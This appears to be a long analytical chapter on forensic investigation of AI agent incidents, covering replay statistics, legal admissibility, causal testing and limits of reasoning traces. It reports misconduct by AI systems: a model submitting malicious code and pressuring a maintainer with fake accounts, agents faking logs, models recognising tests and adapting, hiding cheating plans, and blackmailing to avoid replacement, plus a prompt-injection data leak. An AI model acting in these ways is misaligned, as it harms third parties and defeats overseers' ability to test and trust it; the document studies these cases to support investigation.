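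An agent's output has further causes of variation because its context includes search results, documents and the output of tools. Between the incident and the replay, someone may have edited a document, a share price may have moved or a website may have disappeared. Small differences in the model's output can also lead the agent to take different actions. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer support agent that asks to look up an order in one run and to escalate the complaint in another. The two runs then receive different information, and setting a seed cannot make them match again.

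Finally, the provider may have updated or replaced the model without saying so. Suzuki ran each question five times a day on two consecutive days. Within each day, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs of every question. From the first day to the second, however, the verdict changed on one or two questions, depending on the service, although the model's name stayed the same. An investigator who tested the model on only one day would have called its verdicts stable. Suzuki could not see inside the service and does not claim to know why the verdicts changed.

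### Making a model repeat itself

In September 2025 the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment on the rounding problem. Horace He and his colleagues there argued that changes in batch size caused most of the variation, and that individual calculations were usually repeatable when the batch size stayed the same. The usual explanation had been that AI chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. The team rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that the additions for each request always happen in the same order, whatever the batch size. The model then produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

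The remedy initially caused a 61.5% slowdown, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Later that month, the LMSYS team added the method to SGLang, a free program for running language models, and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In one of the team's tests, 50 runs of a small model produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in the new mode. The team also made seeds work reliably, so an operator can keep the random picks and still repeat them exactly. vLLM, another widely used program, now offers a similar mode on several kinds of chip, according to its *Batch invariance* page.

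Operators have to switch these modes on, and many have reason not to. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang slowed all 11, and the server's total output fell by 56%. Their alternative generates text the fast way, then checks only the requests that need to be repeatable and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches to keep the calculation in the same shape.

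Suzuki asked models to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met regulators' recommendations, sending 70 questions five times a day for two days. All 14 commercial combinations of model and service gave varying output for at least one question, and 12 changed at least one verdict. One model answered the same question "Satisfied" in one run and "Not satisfied" in the next. Suzuki also ran an openly available model, Gemma 4 31B, on his own machine in vLLM's repeatable mode, and all 700 outputs matched byte for byte across repeats of the same question. When he sent eight requests at a time with the mode off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 questions. Turning the mode on made that run take 18% longer.

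Keeping the weights is not enough to repeat a run, however. When Suzuki moved his system to a different type of chip, 30 of the 650 verdicts based on identical input text changed. A second machine with the new chip produced exactly the same results as the first machine with that chip, so the changes came from the type of chip rather than chance. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the program that schedules requests and reuses earlier calculations can also affect the result. To replay a run exactly years later, investigators therefore need to preserve the model, the software and its settings, and a working example of the hardware. Suzuki points out that a chip may go off the market before the law lets a company discard its records.

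If an investigator switches on a repeatable mode after the incident, the replays will agree with each other but may not agree with the incident, because the original answer depended on a seed and a batch that probably nobody recorded. If the service was already running in this mode with a recorded seed, one replay on the same hardware should give exactly the recorded output. *DiFR* (2025) notes that checking which model produced an answer then becomes simple, which would help investigators, who lack attestation of the model version, but that real services often mix several kinds of chip and software.

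### What counts as the same result

Before two examiners compare replays, they need to agree on what has to match. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports a rerun of 50 long outputs from a large model in ordinary mode. Only one output repeated word for word, but 41 led to the same verdict. An incident investigator needs to know whether the assistant requests a transfer, for how much and to which account. Differences in wording, such as "I'll make the transfer now" versus "Proceeding with the transfer", usually don't matter.

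Two runs can also reach the same outcome on different grounds. In Suzuki's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 questions in a day but cited different passages on 23. If the dispute is about which document led the assistant to recommend a product, comparing only the recommendations would miss the difference. The experts should write down in advance which actions, amounts and sources have to agree, because it is tempting to relax these criteria after seeing the results.

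### What the system did, and how disposed it was to do it

Investigators can often establish what a system did without running it again. Suppose the advice firm's log shows that the assistant requested a transfer at 10:14, and the bank's records show the same transfer. The money has still gone even if no replay reproduces the request. A second examiner with a copy of the log will find the same entry.

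This requires a complete log. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the context the model received, its output, the action the software extracted from that output, the tool call and its result, any retries, the outcomes of safety checks and every change to the agent's stored information. Without the context, for example, an examiner can show that the assistant requested the transfer but perhaps not what it had read beforehand.

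Only repeated runs can measure how likely the system was to request the transfer, because one event is little evidence of how often it would happen. The firm needs to know the frequency to decide whether it can switch the assistant back on, and later to check whether a repair has worked. A court may need it to decide whether the provider should have foreseen the problem.

An investigator can start the replay just before the transfer, with the recorded context, or from the client's first message. Starting just before the transfer shows how likely the assistant was to request it at that point. Starting from the first message also shows how likely the assistant was to reach that point. If only 5% of full sessions get there, and the assistant then requests the transfer 70% of the time, the overall rate is 3.5%. Both rates are correct, but a lawyer for the client would probably quote the 70% and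 a lawyer for the provider the 3.5%.

Replaying from the start is also harder. The investigator can feed the assistant the recorded results of its tool calls only while it makes the same calls as before. Once it makes a different call, no recorded result exists, and somebody has to supply a realistic imitation of the missing document or website. Replaying a single step avoids this and is cheap. Suzuki's experiments on commercial models involved at least 9,800 requests and cost an estimated $1,291.

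Both questions came up in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge with open internet access. It ran the challenge 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. That is about 8% of the runs, but they were spread across several models, so it is not the rate for any one of them. AISI had to run further experiments to find out how prone a particular model was to behave this way.

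### How many replays it takes

Suppose the assistant requests an unauthorised transfer in 1% of runs. An investigator who replays the session ten times will most likely never see it, since the chance of ten clean runs is 0.99^10, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the investigator needs enough replays, *n*, to bring the chance of seeing nothing down to 5%:

```
0.99^n ≤ 0.05
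n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1
so n = 299
```

The number rises quickly as the behaviour gets rarer:

| Share of runs in which the behaviour occurs | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This works only if the replays are independent. In a fully repeatable mode, 299 replays with the same seed count as only one, so the investigator must use a new seed each time. SGLang's page on *Deterministic inference* gives 42 as the default seed in its repeatable mode, so an investigator who forgets to change the seed could collect 299 identical answers and mistake them for strong evidence.

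If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, behaviour that occurs in only 0.1% of them will still occur about ten times a day. Investigators also hear about a conversation because it went wrong, so a low rate in replays is no reason to doubt that the reported behaviour happened.

Seeing the behaviour once in 299 replays shows that the system can do it, but the true rate could be several times higher or lower than 1 in 299. If the assistant instead requests the transfer in 140 of 200 replays, the 95% range for the true rate is about 63% to 76%, which is narrow enough for most purposes.

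### When the behaviour does not reappear

If a provider tells a court that its engineers could not reproduce the fault, the court should ask how many times they tried. Under the 3/*n* rule, *n* replays without an error leave open an error rate of up to about 3/*n*. Twenty clean replays leave open a rate of up to about 14% (slightly below 3/20, because the rule is less accurate for so few runs), while 300 lower the limit to 1%. Suzuki applies the same reasoning to his own results, noting that five identical answers rule out only a chance of variation above 45% per run.

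Clean replays can still rule out some explanations. Suppose the client's expert says that a false document in the retrieval store makes the assistant request the transfer about 70% of the time. If the provider replays the same context 20 times with the document present and sees no transfer request, the 70% figure is almost certainly wrong. If the expert had said 1%, the same result would be unsurprising, since it would happen 82% of the time.

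All this assumes that the replay conditions match those of the incident. If the provider has updated the model, or someone has since deleted the false document, clean replays are evidence about the current system. They may reassure current clients, but they are weak evidence about the incident in which a client lost money. An investigator should report which conditions matched, which did not, and which nobody could check.

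A failed replay also doesn't show that somebody forged the log. The log may be false, as with the OpenAI agents that faked some of their records, but investigators need other evidence to show that, such as a bank statement missing a payment that the log lists.

### Does chance output keep evidence out of court?

A general rule against admitting results from systems that give different answers to the same question would exclude some of the DNA evidence that courts regularly hear.

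Crime laboratories often find DNA from several people on one object, such as the grip of a gun. Programs such as STRmix calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person did. STRmix can't check every possible combination of genetic profiles, so it explores them through a long series of random steps. Two runs on the same sample therefore give slightly different ratios. Laboratories measure this variation by running the program repeatedly on the same samples, and they also test the program on mixtures whose contributors they know. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court held that STRmix evidence was admissible under *Daubert*.

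The case that best supports the lawyer is *Matter of Weber* (2024), from the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York. A beneficiary of a family trust complained that the trustee, his aunt, had kept a holiday property in the Bahamas too long. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if it had sold the property and invested the money. He used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculations, but could not remember what he had asked it, say what sources it had used or explain how it worked.

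The judge himself used three of the court's computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in a certain Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He accepted that the differences were small, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all calls into question the reliability" of Copilot as a source of evidence. He held that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI, and that courts should hold a Frye hearing before admitting it.

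The three answers differ by about 0.3%. STRmix's ratios can vary by much more than that between runs, so the amount of variation can't be what separates the two cases.

One difference is that the judge's question has a definite answer. Once someone has settled how to treat dividends and fees, the fund's published returns determine the value, and a spreadsheet will give the same figure every time. At least two of Copilot's answers must therefore have been wrong or have rested on different unstated assumptions. STRmix's ratio is an estimate from a random search, so it is expected to vary somewhat, and the variation rarely affects the conclusion. A jury would draw much the same inference from a ratio of 40 million as from one of 50 million.

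More importantly, laboratories had measured STRmix's variation and could explain where it came from, while nobody had measured Copilot's. The judge in *Weber* drew a similar contrast by citing *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court accepted another DNA-mixture program after a full Frye hearing. Experts in that case had explained the program's mathematics and pointed to peer-reviewed studies. In *Weber*, the court had no evidence about Copilot's reliability.

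*Weber* is also weak authority for a general rule. It comes from a trial court, and the judge had already rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons, including that his calculation started from a date more than three years before the trust owned the property. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the court needed no special rule for AI, because experts have always had to show their working. An expert who used a spreadsheet would have to hand it over too. This seems right, and it explains the result better than the variation in Copilot's answers does. Ranson's failure to show his working would have counted against him even if Copilot had given the same figure on all three computers.

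Evidence that varies can still be admissible, but an expert who has neither measured nor explained the variation will struggle. An expert who replays an incident should therefore give the court a frequency instead of a single output. An individual run of the assistant may not be repeatable, but another expert can check the claim that it requested the transfer in 140 of 200 runs. If the opposing expert does 200 runs under the same conditions, the number of transfer requests should usually fall between about 122 and 158. If it is 40, one of them has probably used a different model, context or setting, and they can look for the discrepancy. This is close to what ACPO asked for, since a third party can follow the same process and get the same result within a stated margin.

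Such a replay would also help answer the question in the draft note to Rule 707 about whether someone can reproduce the output. It would still be less well tested than STRmix, since nobody has yet tried replay on a comparable set of incidents with known causes.

### When the model recognises the replay

The calculations so far rest on the increasingly doubtful assumption that a model behaves the same in a replay as in ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a test may give the answer evaluators expect instead of acting as it ordinarily would. Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal the test, which is a risk when the recorded responses run out and an investigator has to invent new ones.

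Running more replays won't correct this. Suppose the assistant requests unauthorised transfers in 1% of real sessions, but recognises 90% of replays and never makes the request in those. The rate in replays will be 0.1%, so 299 replays will have only a 26% chance of revealing the behaviour. If they don't, the investigator will calculate with 95% confidence that the rate is 1% or less, which the replays don't justify. That limit happens to be about right in this example, but if the true rate were 5%, the investigator would still have a 22% chance of seeing no such requests and reporting the same limit.

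Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI investigated this after its July incident. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated copies of the original test. It often reasoned, as it had in the incident, that its targets were simulated, and it gave invalid justifications.

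The model's misunderstanding of its situation may not fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The real-world incident supports this recommendation, because the model attacked a real person while believing that its targets were simulated.

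Good behaviour in a replay is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or awareness of the test. The replays alone can't settle this, since either would lead to fewer attacks.

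An investigator can reduce the problem by using the real recorded context where possible, and by varying how much a replay looks like a test. Anthropic did this when it edited the transcript of one of its own incidents. If the behaviour becomes more or less common as the replay becomes more realistic, the investigator knows that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, and roughly in which direction. No change is mildly reassuring, though the model may have recognised every version as a test.

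Investigators can also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but this may become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, the model may still have suspected one.

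An expert who has seen no unauthorised transfer in 299 replays can tell a court that the rate in replays is probably below about 1%. To say the same about the assistant's work with real clients, the expert would need separate evidence that the assistant behaves the same way with them as it does in replays. The firm's ordinary logs are the best place to look for that evidence.

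## Establishing why the system acted as it did

An expert who has measured how often the assistant requests unauthorised transfers still has to explain why it does so. Digital examiners face an older form of this problem, which they call attribution. They can often show that a particular computer sent an email or attacked a website, but a court wants to know which person was responsible, and the commands may have come from an intruder rather than the computer's owner.

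### Blaming a Trojan

In September 2001 a flood of internet traffic disabled the web server of the Port of Houston, Texas. Investigators traced it to the home computer of Aaron Caffrey, a teenager in Dorset, England. The prosecution said he was trying to knock a chatroom user offline after she insulted Americans, and had disrupted the port by accident. According to The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003), both sides agreed that the attack came from his computer. Caffrey said that hackers had taken control of it with a Trojan, a harmful program that poses as a useful one.

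The forensic examination found attack tools but no trace of a Trojan. The defence argued that the Trojan could have wiped itself, and the prosecution's expert evidence was that no such technology existed. The jury acquitted Caffrey after three hours. The prosecution expert Neil Barrett told The Register, "It's difficult to prove something hasn't happened."

Brenner, Carrier and Henninger (2005), in *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, accept that a Trojan can vanish without trace, but only with some luck. A wiping tool overwrites a file before deleting it, but it cannot wipe itself, so an examiner may recover the tool. The operating system may have saved part of the Trojan to disk when memory was full. Wiping can also leave a blank entry in a table whose other entries are all valid. But ordinary use gradually overwrites these traces, and the police arrested Caffrey about four months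 after the attack. Even clear signs of wiping would not have proved that there had been a Trojan, since people also wipe files for privacy or to hide their own crimes.

In Julie Amero's case, the jury believed too much of the computer evidence. She was a substitute teacher in Norwich, Connecticut, and in 2004 her classroom computer displayed pornographic pop-ups in front of her pupils. iTnews' *Teacher wins retrial in porn case* reports that a detective testified she had visited the pornographic site intentionally, while the defence blamed adware and spyware. In January 2007 the jury convicted her on four counts that carried up to 40 years in prison. Defence specialists had examined the computer, but Fox News' *Connecticut teacher gets new trial on web porn charges* reports that they could not tell the jury everything they thought would clear her.

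The state crime laboratory then examined the computer again, and the prosecutor confirmed that the jury had heard some erroneous information, according to Sunbelt Blog's *Teacher granted new trial in pornographic pop-up case*. A judge ordered a new trial, which never took place. ABA Journal's *4-Year Saga Ends With Fine, Dropped Charges* reports that Amero paid a fine and gave up her teaching licence. *Digital Investigation and the Trojan Defense, Revisited* attributes the pictures to a spyware program called NewDotNet. It adds that investigators had copied the disk with Ghost, a backup program that in some versions leaves out deleted data unless the user changes its settings.

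Browser records can show that the browser requested a page without showing that somebody chose to visit it. Brenner and colleagues observe that defendants who raise the Trojan defence usually challenge the thoroughness of the search and rarely the forensic technique, because examiners used to look for illegal files without asking how they got there. They recommend that examiners find out who could have sat at the computer, which programs start automatically, and which ones accept connections from outside. If examiners find a Trojan, they should establish what it could do, when it arrived and whether it ever ran.

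Investigators can also ask whether the Trojan explains the pattern of what happened. Eugene Pitts, an Alabama accountant, blamed a virus for more than $630,000 of income missing from his own tax returns, although the returns he had filed for clients contained no such errors. The jury still acquitted him. Positive evidence about the user is better, such as an internet provider's records that show the download but no traffic to a Trojan.

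Richard and colleagues warn that some newer malware runs only in memory, so examiners who switch off a computer before copying its disk may destroy the evidence that would clear its owner. They want examiners to analyse memory as well, partly because few defendants can afford to hunt for malware themselves. They also report that blaming malware had little success as a defence in American criminal courts in the decade before they wrote, with no published acquittals in cases where it was the main argument.

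### When someone plants text for an AI agent to read

The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the claim that an outsider misled it through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent reads. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

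An investigator can adapt the questions about Trojans:

| Trojan on a computer | Planted text in an agent's input |
|---|---|
| Was it on the computer? | Was it in the context the model received? |
| Did it arrive before the crime? | Did the model receive it before requesting the action? |
| Was it capable of this crime? | Did it ask for this action, such as a transfer to this account? |
| Did it ever run? | Does the action become rarer without it? |

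It is easier to establish whether planted text was present than whether a Trojan was. A Trojan can erase itself, and Caffrey could hardly have produced a program that had done so. Planted text has to be in the model's context to affect it, so a complete record of the context will include it. A company that blames planted text for its agent's behaviour should therefore be able to produce the text, unless its records are incomplete. Many agents' records are, however. OpenClaw, for example, does not save the full context.

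Causation is harder to settle. A Trojan can attack a port without any help from the computer's owner, but planted instructions do nothing unless the model follows them, and models often ignore them. Finding a malicious email in the agent's context therefore doesn't prove that it caused the agent's action, just as finding a Trojan on a computer doesn't prove that it ran. Even if the email did mislead the agent, the investigator still has to explain why the agent followed a stranger's instructions and why it had access to the data.

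### The agent selected the act

In Caffrey's case, nobody needed to explain why the computer attacked the port. It followed commands, and the only dispute was over who gave them. With an AI agent, an investigator may know who gave the instructions and still not know why the agent acted as it did. Suppose a client tells the advice firm's assistant to "move my savings somewhere better" and it buys the fraudulent product. The assistant chose that purchase from many possible actions, without the client asking for it and possibly without any attacker involved.

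Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for explaining such a choice, adapted from methods for investigating human error in industries such as aviation. It divides causes into three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Example | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt, scaffolding | In May 2025 a changed system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | System prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documents, record of changes |
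| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | A support agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests blocks it from the customer's order history | User's prompts, outside material the agent read, the tools' permissions, errors and state |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | A coding agent overlooks a function that already exists and writes a duplicate | Written reasoning, responses, actions |

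The written reasoning, responses and actions can also help with the other two categories. To reconstruct the incident, investigators need the model version and settings, and access to the system itself.

System and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which come last in the chain of causes. The paper illustrates the four kinds of cognitive error with an agent that adds payments to a website. The agent may miss existing code (observation), fail to grasp that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out the handling of failed payments (execution). Despite the name, these are flaws in visible behaviour, and the framework does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

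The framework is a good source of hypotheses, but it doesn't test them. In the EchoLeak case, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden instructions as untrusted or recognised them and complied anyway. The leaked data would be the same either way. Without further evidence to distinguish the two, "the agent misunderstood" describes the bad result without explaining it.

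System factors can be unclear even to the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which became excessively flattering. OpenAI had made several training changes that each looked beneficial, and afterwards could say only that in combination they "may have played a part".

### Three investigators, one incident

How much an investigator can establish depends heavily on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish full access (the model's internals and training data), deployment-side access (the logs and configuration of its use) and outside-only access (inputs and outputs). Real cases often mix these levels, since an investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply the three levels to their invented case of the financial assistant, which steered clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggered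 an unauthorised transaction.

The model's provider has full access. It links the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data using training-data attribution, methods for estimating which training examples most influenced an output. The paper rates this link as high confidence.

The advice firm uses its deployment-side access to compare the prompts, the retrieval store, the tool calls and the logs of its policy checks. It finds that the suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the checks ran as configured. These findings support a medium-confidence account of what happened in the deployment.

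The regulator has only outside access to the assistant. It builds a surrogate model that imitates the assistant, and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic. But it cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs, and the provider has since updated the real model. The regulator therefore has low confidence in its conclusion.

The ranking is sensible, but "high confidence" overstates the strength of the provider's evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves say that techniques such as training-data attribution are approximate and hard for others to reproduce, and that they can indicate a cause but don't automatically prove it. The provider could get better evidence by running the firm's recorded inputs through the model as it was before the fine-tuning. If the steering disappeared, the case against the fine-tuning would be much stronger. Because the provider has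 an interest in avoiding blame, a finding that its own fine-tuning was poisoned is more believable than a finding that the firm was at fault.

An entry that the firm found to have no effect on its own may still have mattered in combination with the poisoned fine-tuning. The checks ran as configured but still let an unauthorised transaction through, so the configuration may be one of the causes.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

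Investigators have already produced one detailed public reconstruction of this kind. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's data to establish what the system had taken her for at each moment:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
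|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
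| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but never classified her as one. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it never identified her steady movement across the road. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

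At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that this would no longer work and detected an emergency. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they had designed the system to delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

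The one-second delay probably made less difference than the lost positions. The system could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it could have cut the car's speed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, on top of the gentle slowing already under way for a turn. By this rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph. Recognising her path two or three seconds earlier could have prevented the crash.

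The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test of this point. At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The test doesn't isolate one cause, because the new version contained many other changes.

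The investigators examined the operator and the company as well as the software. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, rarely reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at its operators, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in automated mode, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

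The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Someone studying the same timeline to improve the software would reasonably have put the lost positions first.

### Would an AI agent's logs be enough?

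The Tempe logs were sufficient mainly because they recorded the system's intermediate results. These included the classification and predicted path that the next piece of software used to steer and brake. Engineers had also written the rules connecting these values, such as discarding an object's history when its classification changed, so investigators could learn from the design why one value led to the next. Video, phone records and braking tests at the site provided separate checks.

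The logs did not show why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The NTSB treated such errors as normal in a system under development and, instead of trying to explain this one, asked why nothing else had prevented the crash.

A language-model agent has no equivalent of the middle columns of that table. A good log records the context that went in and the tool call that came out. The model performs billions of calculations between the two, and none of them carries a label such as "treats this email as an instruction". The model may not have relied on its written reasoning, even though that reasoning looks like a record of intermediate results.

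The scaffolding is much more like Uber's software. If it sent a transfer twice because the bank replied slowly, or skipped an approval check below a certain amount, an investigator can establish this from the logs and the code, and can learn from company records why nobody had to approve the transfer. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of changes made after release, safeguards, and who approves what, along with the technical logs. They also caution that agents' current memory systems may not be good enough for tracing an incident. Investigators trying to prevent a repeat could learn much of what they need from such evidence, as they did in Tempe, without explaining the model's choice.

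Even this can be impossible if the developer hasn't kept the records. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, and that it kept nothing under its agreements with some business customers.

### Changing one input and replaying

If investigators cannot explain the model's choice from the logs, they can change one thing in the recorded context, run both versions many times and compare the results. The calculations for replay show why the number of runs matters. In the earlier example, the assistant requested the transfer in 140 of 200 runs with a suspicious document present and in 3 of 200 without it. Such a comparison is the best evidence of cause most investigators can get, because it measures the document's effect on the model's behaviour and does not depend on anyone's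 interpretation of the model.

The choice of replacement matters because deleting a long document also shortens the context and moves everything after it, either of which might affect the model. A better test swaps in an ordinary document of similar length, then changes only the suspicious sentence in the original. Even a small edit can affect the model for an unexpected reason. For example, renaming function inputs in the study by Karvonen and colleagues showed that the names mattered, but not how the model used them.

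Testing inputs one at a time can also miss causes that work together. Suppose the provider has kept the model as it was before the poisoned fine-tuning, and runs all four combinations:

| Share of runs with a transfer request | Document present | Document replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Model used in the incident | 70% | 1.5% |
| Same model before fine-tuning | 2% | 1% |

Either replacing the document or using the earlier model removes nearly all of the requests. Both are causes, and the effect can't be divided into percentages because neither does much without the other. The advice firm can fill in only the first row, so it would probably blame the document alone. The opposite mistake is possible when two planted documents are each sufficient, because removing only one changes nothing. An investigator who never removes both may conclude that neither was a cause.

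### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this sometimes reveals what they intend to do. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments published in 2025 in which OpenAI's models wrote out plans to cheat on coding tasks and then cheated. But when researchers penalised the models for writing such plans, the models could learn to hide their intentions and go on cheating. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning during training.

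Omissions are common even without such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. If planted text influenced an assistant in a similar way, its reasoning could easily contain only plausible financial arguments and omit the text.

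These hints were simple enough to use without much thought. METR repeated the experiment with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) and found that models almost always revealed a hint when they had to reason in writing to use it. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy for a complicated plan, such as splitting a transfer into several payments to avoid a check, than for a simple nudge towards one product. This advantage may not last, since AISI reported in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor.

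A reason that does appear in the text may still have had little effect. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Uzay Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Some models wrote about preserving themselves before doing so. The researchers went back to that point in the reasoning, had the model continue in other ways, and compared how often it went on to blackmail. The sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect. Similarly, in AISI's study of Mythos 5, the model's written belief that its targets were simulated may not fully explain its attacks.

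An investigator can still learn a lot from written reasoning. If the assistant wrote "the document tells me to use this account" before requesting the transfer, that is an excellent reason to test the document, and it shows that the instruction had reached the model's reasoning before the act. If the reasoning doesn't mention the document, that is much weaker evidence, and the document should still be tested.

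### The model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features that represented Texas, which then led to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement showed that the model used these features to reach its answer, whereas seeing the Texas features active would have shown only that it represented Texas.

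The same study found that a model gave a false account of how it had added two numbers. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

This work is impressive, but it is a long way from explaining an agent's transfer. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied mostly short prompts, whereas an agent may act on many pages of text. The tools Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help predict the effect of editing the prompt, which is also discouraging because that is very close to what an incident investigator needs to know.

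The system's internal activity during the incident is almost always lost, so an investigator has to recreate it by replaying the context. Internal evidence therefore has all the weaknesses of replay as well as its own. For now, its best use is to suggest which input to change, or to choose between explanations that replay cannot distinguish, such as the two accounts of EchoLeak. Any tool used to choose between explanations would need validation on models with known faults.

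### What "cause" should mean in a report to a court

The most useful definition for an expert's report is a comparison. A factor was a cause of the transfer if the assistant would probably not have requested it without that factor, everything else being the same. Because the assistant's behaviour varies from run to run, the expert has to get from two rates to a statement about one event. If *p₁* is the rate with the document and *p₀* the rate without it, the share of transfer requests that would not have happened without the document is:

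```
(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.70 − 0.015) / 0.70 ≈ 0.98
```

So the document probably made the difference in this case. If the rate without the document were 50%, the share would be only 29%, and this request would probably have happened anyway, although the document would still have made a transfer request more likely. The calculation assumes that the document never prevented a request the assistant would otherwise have made, and that the replays match the conditions of the incident.

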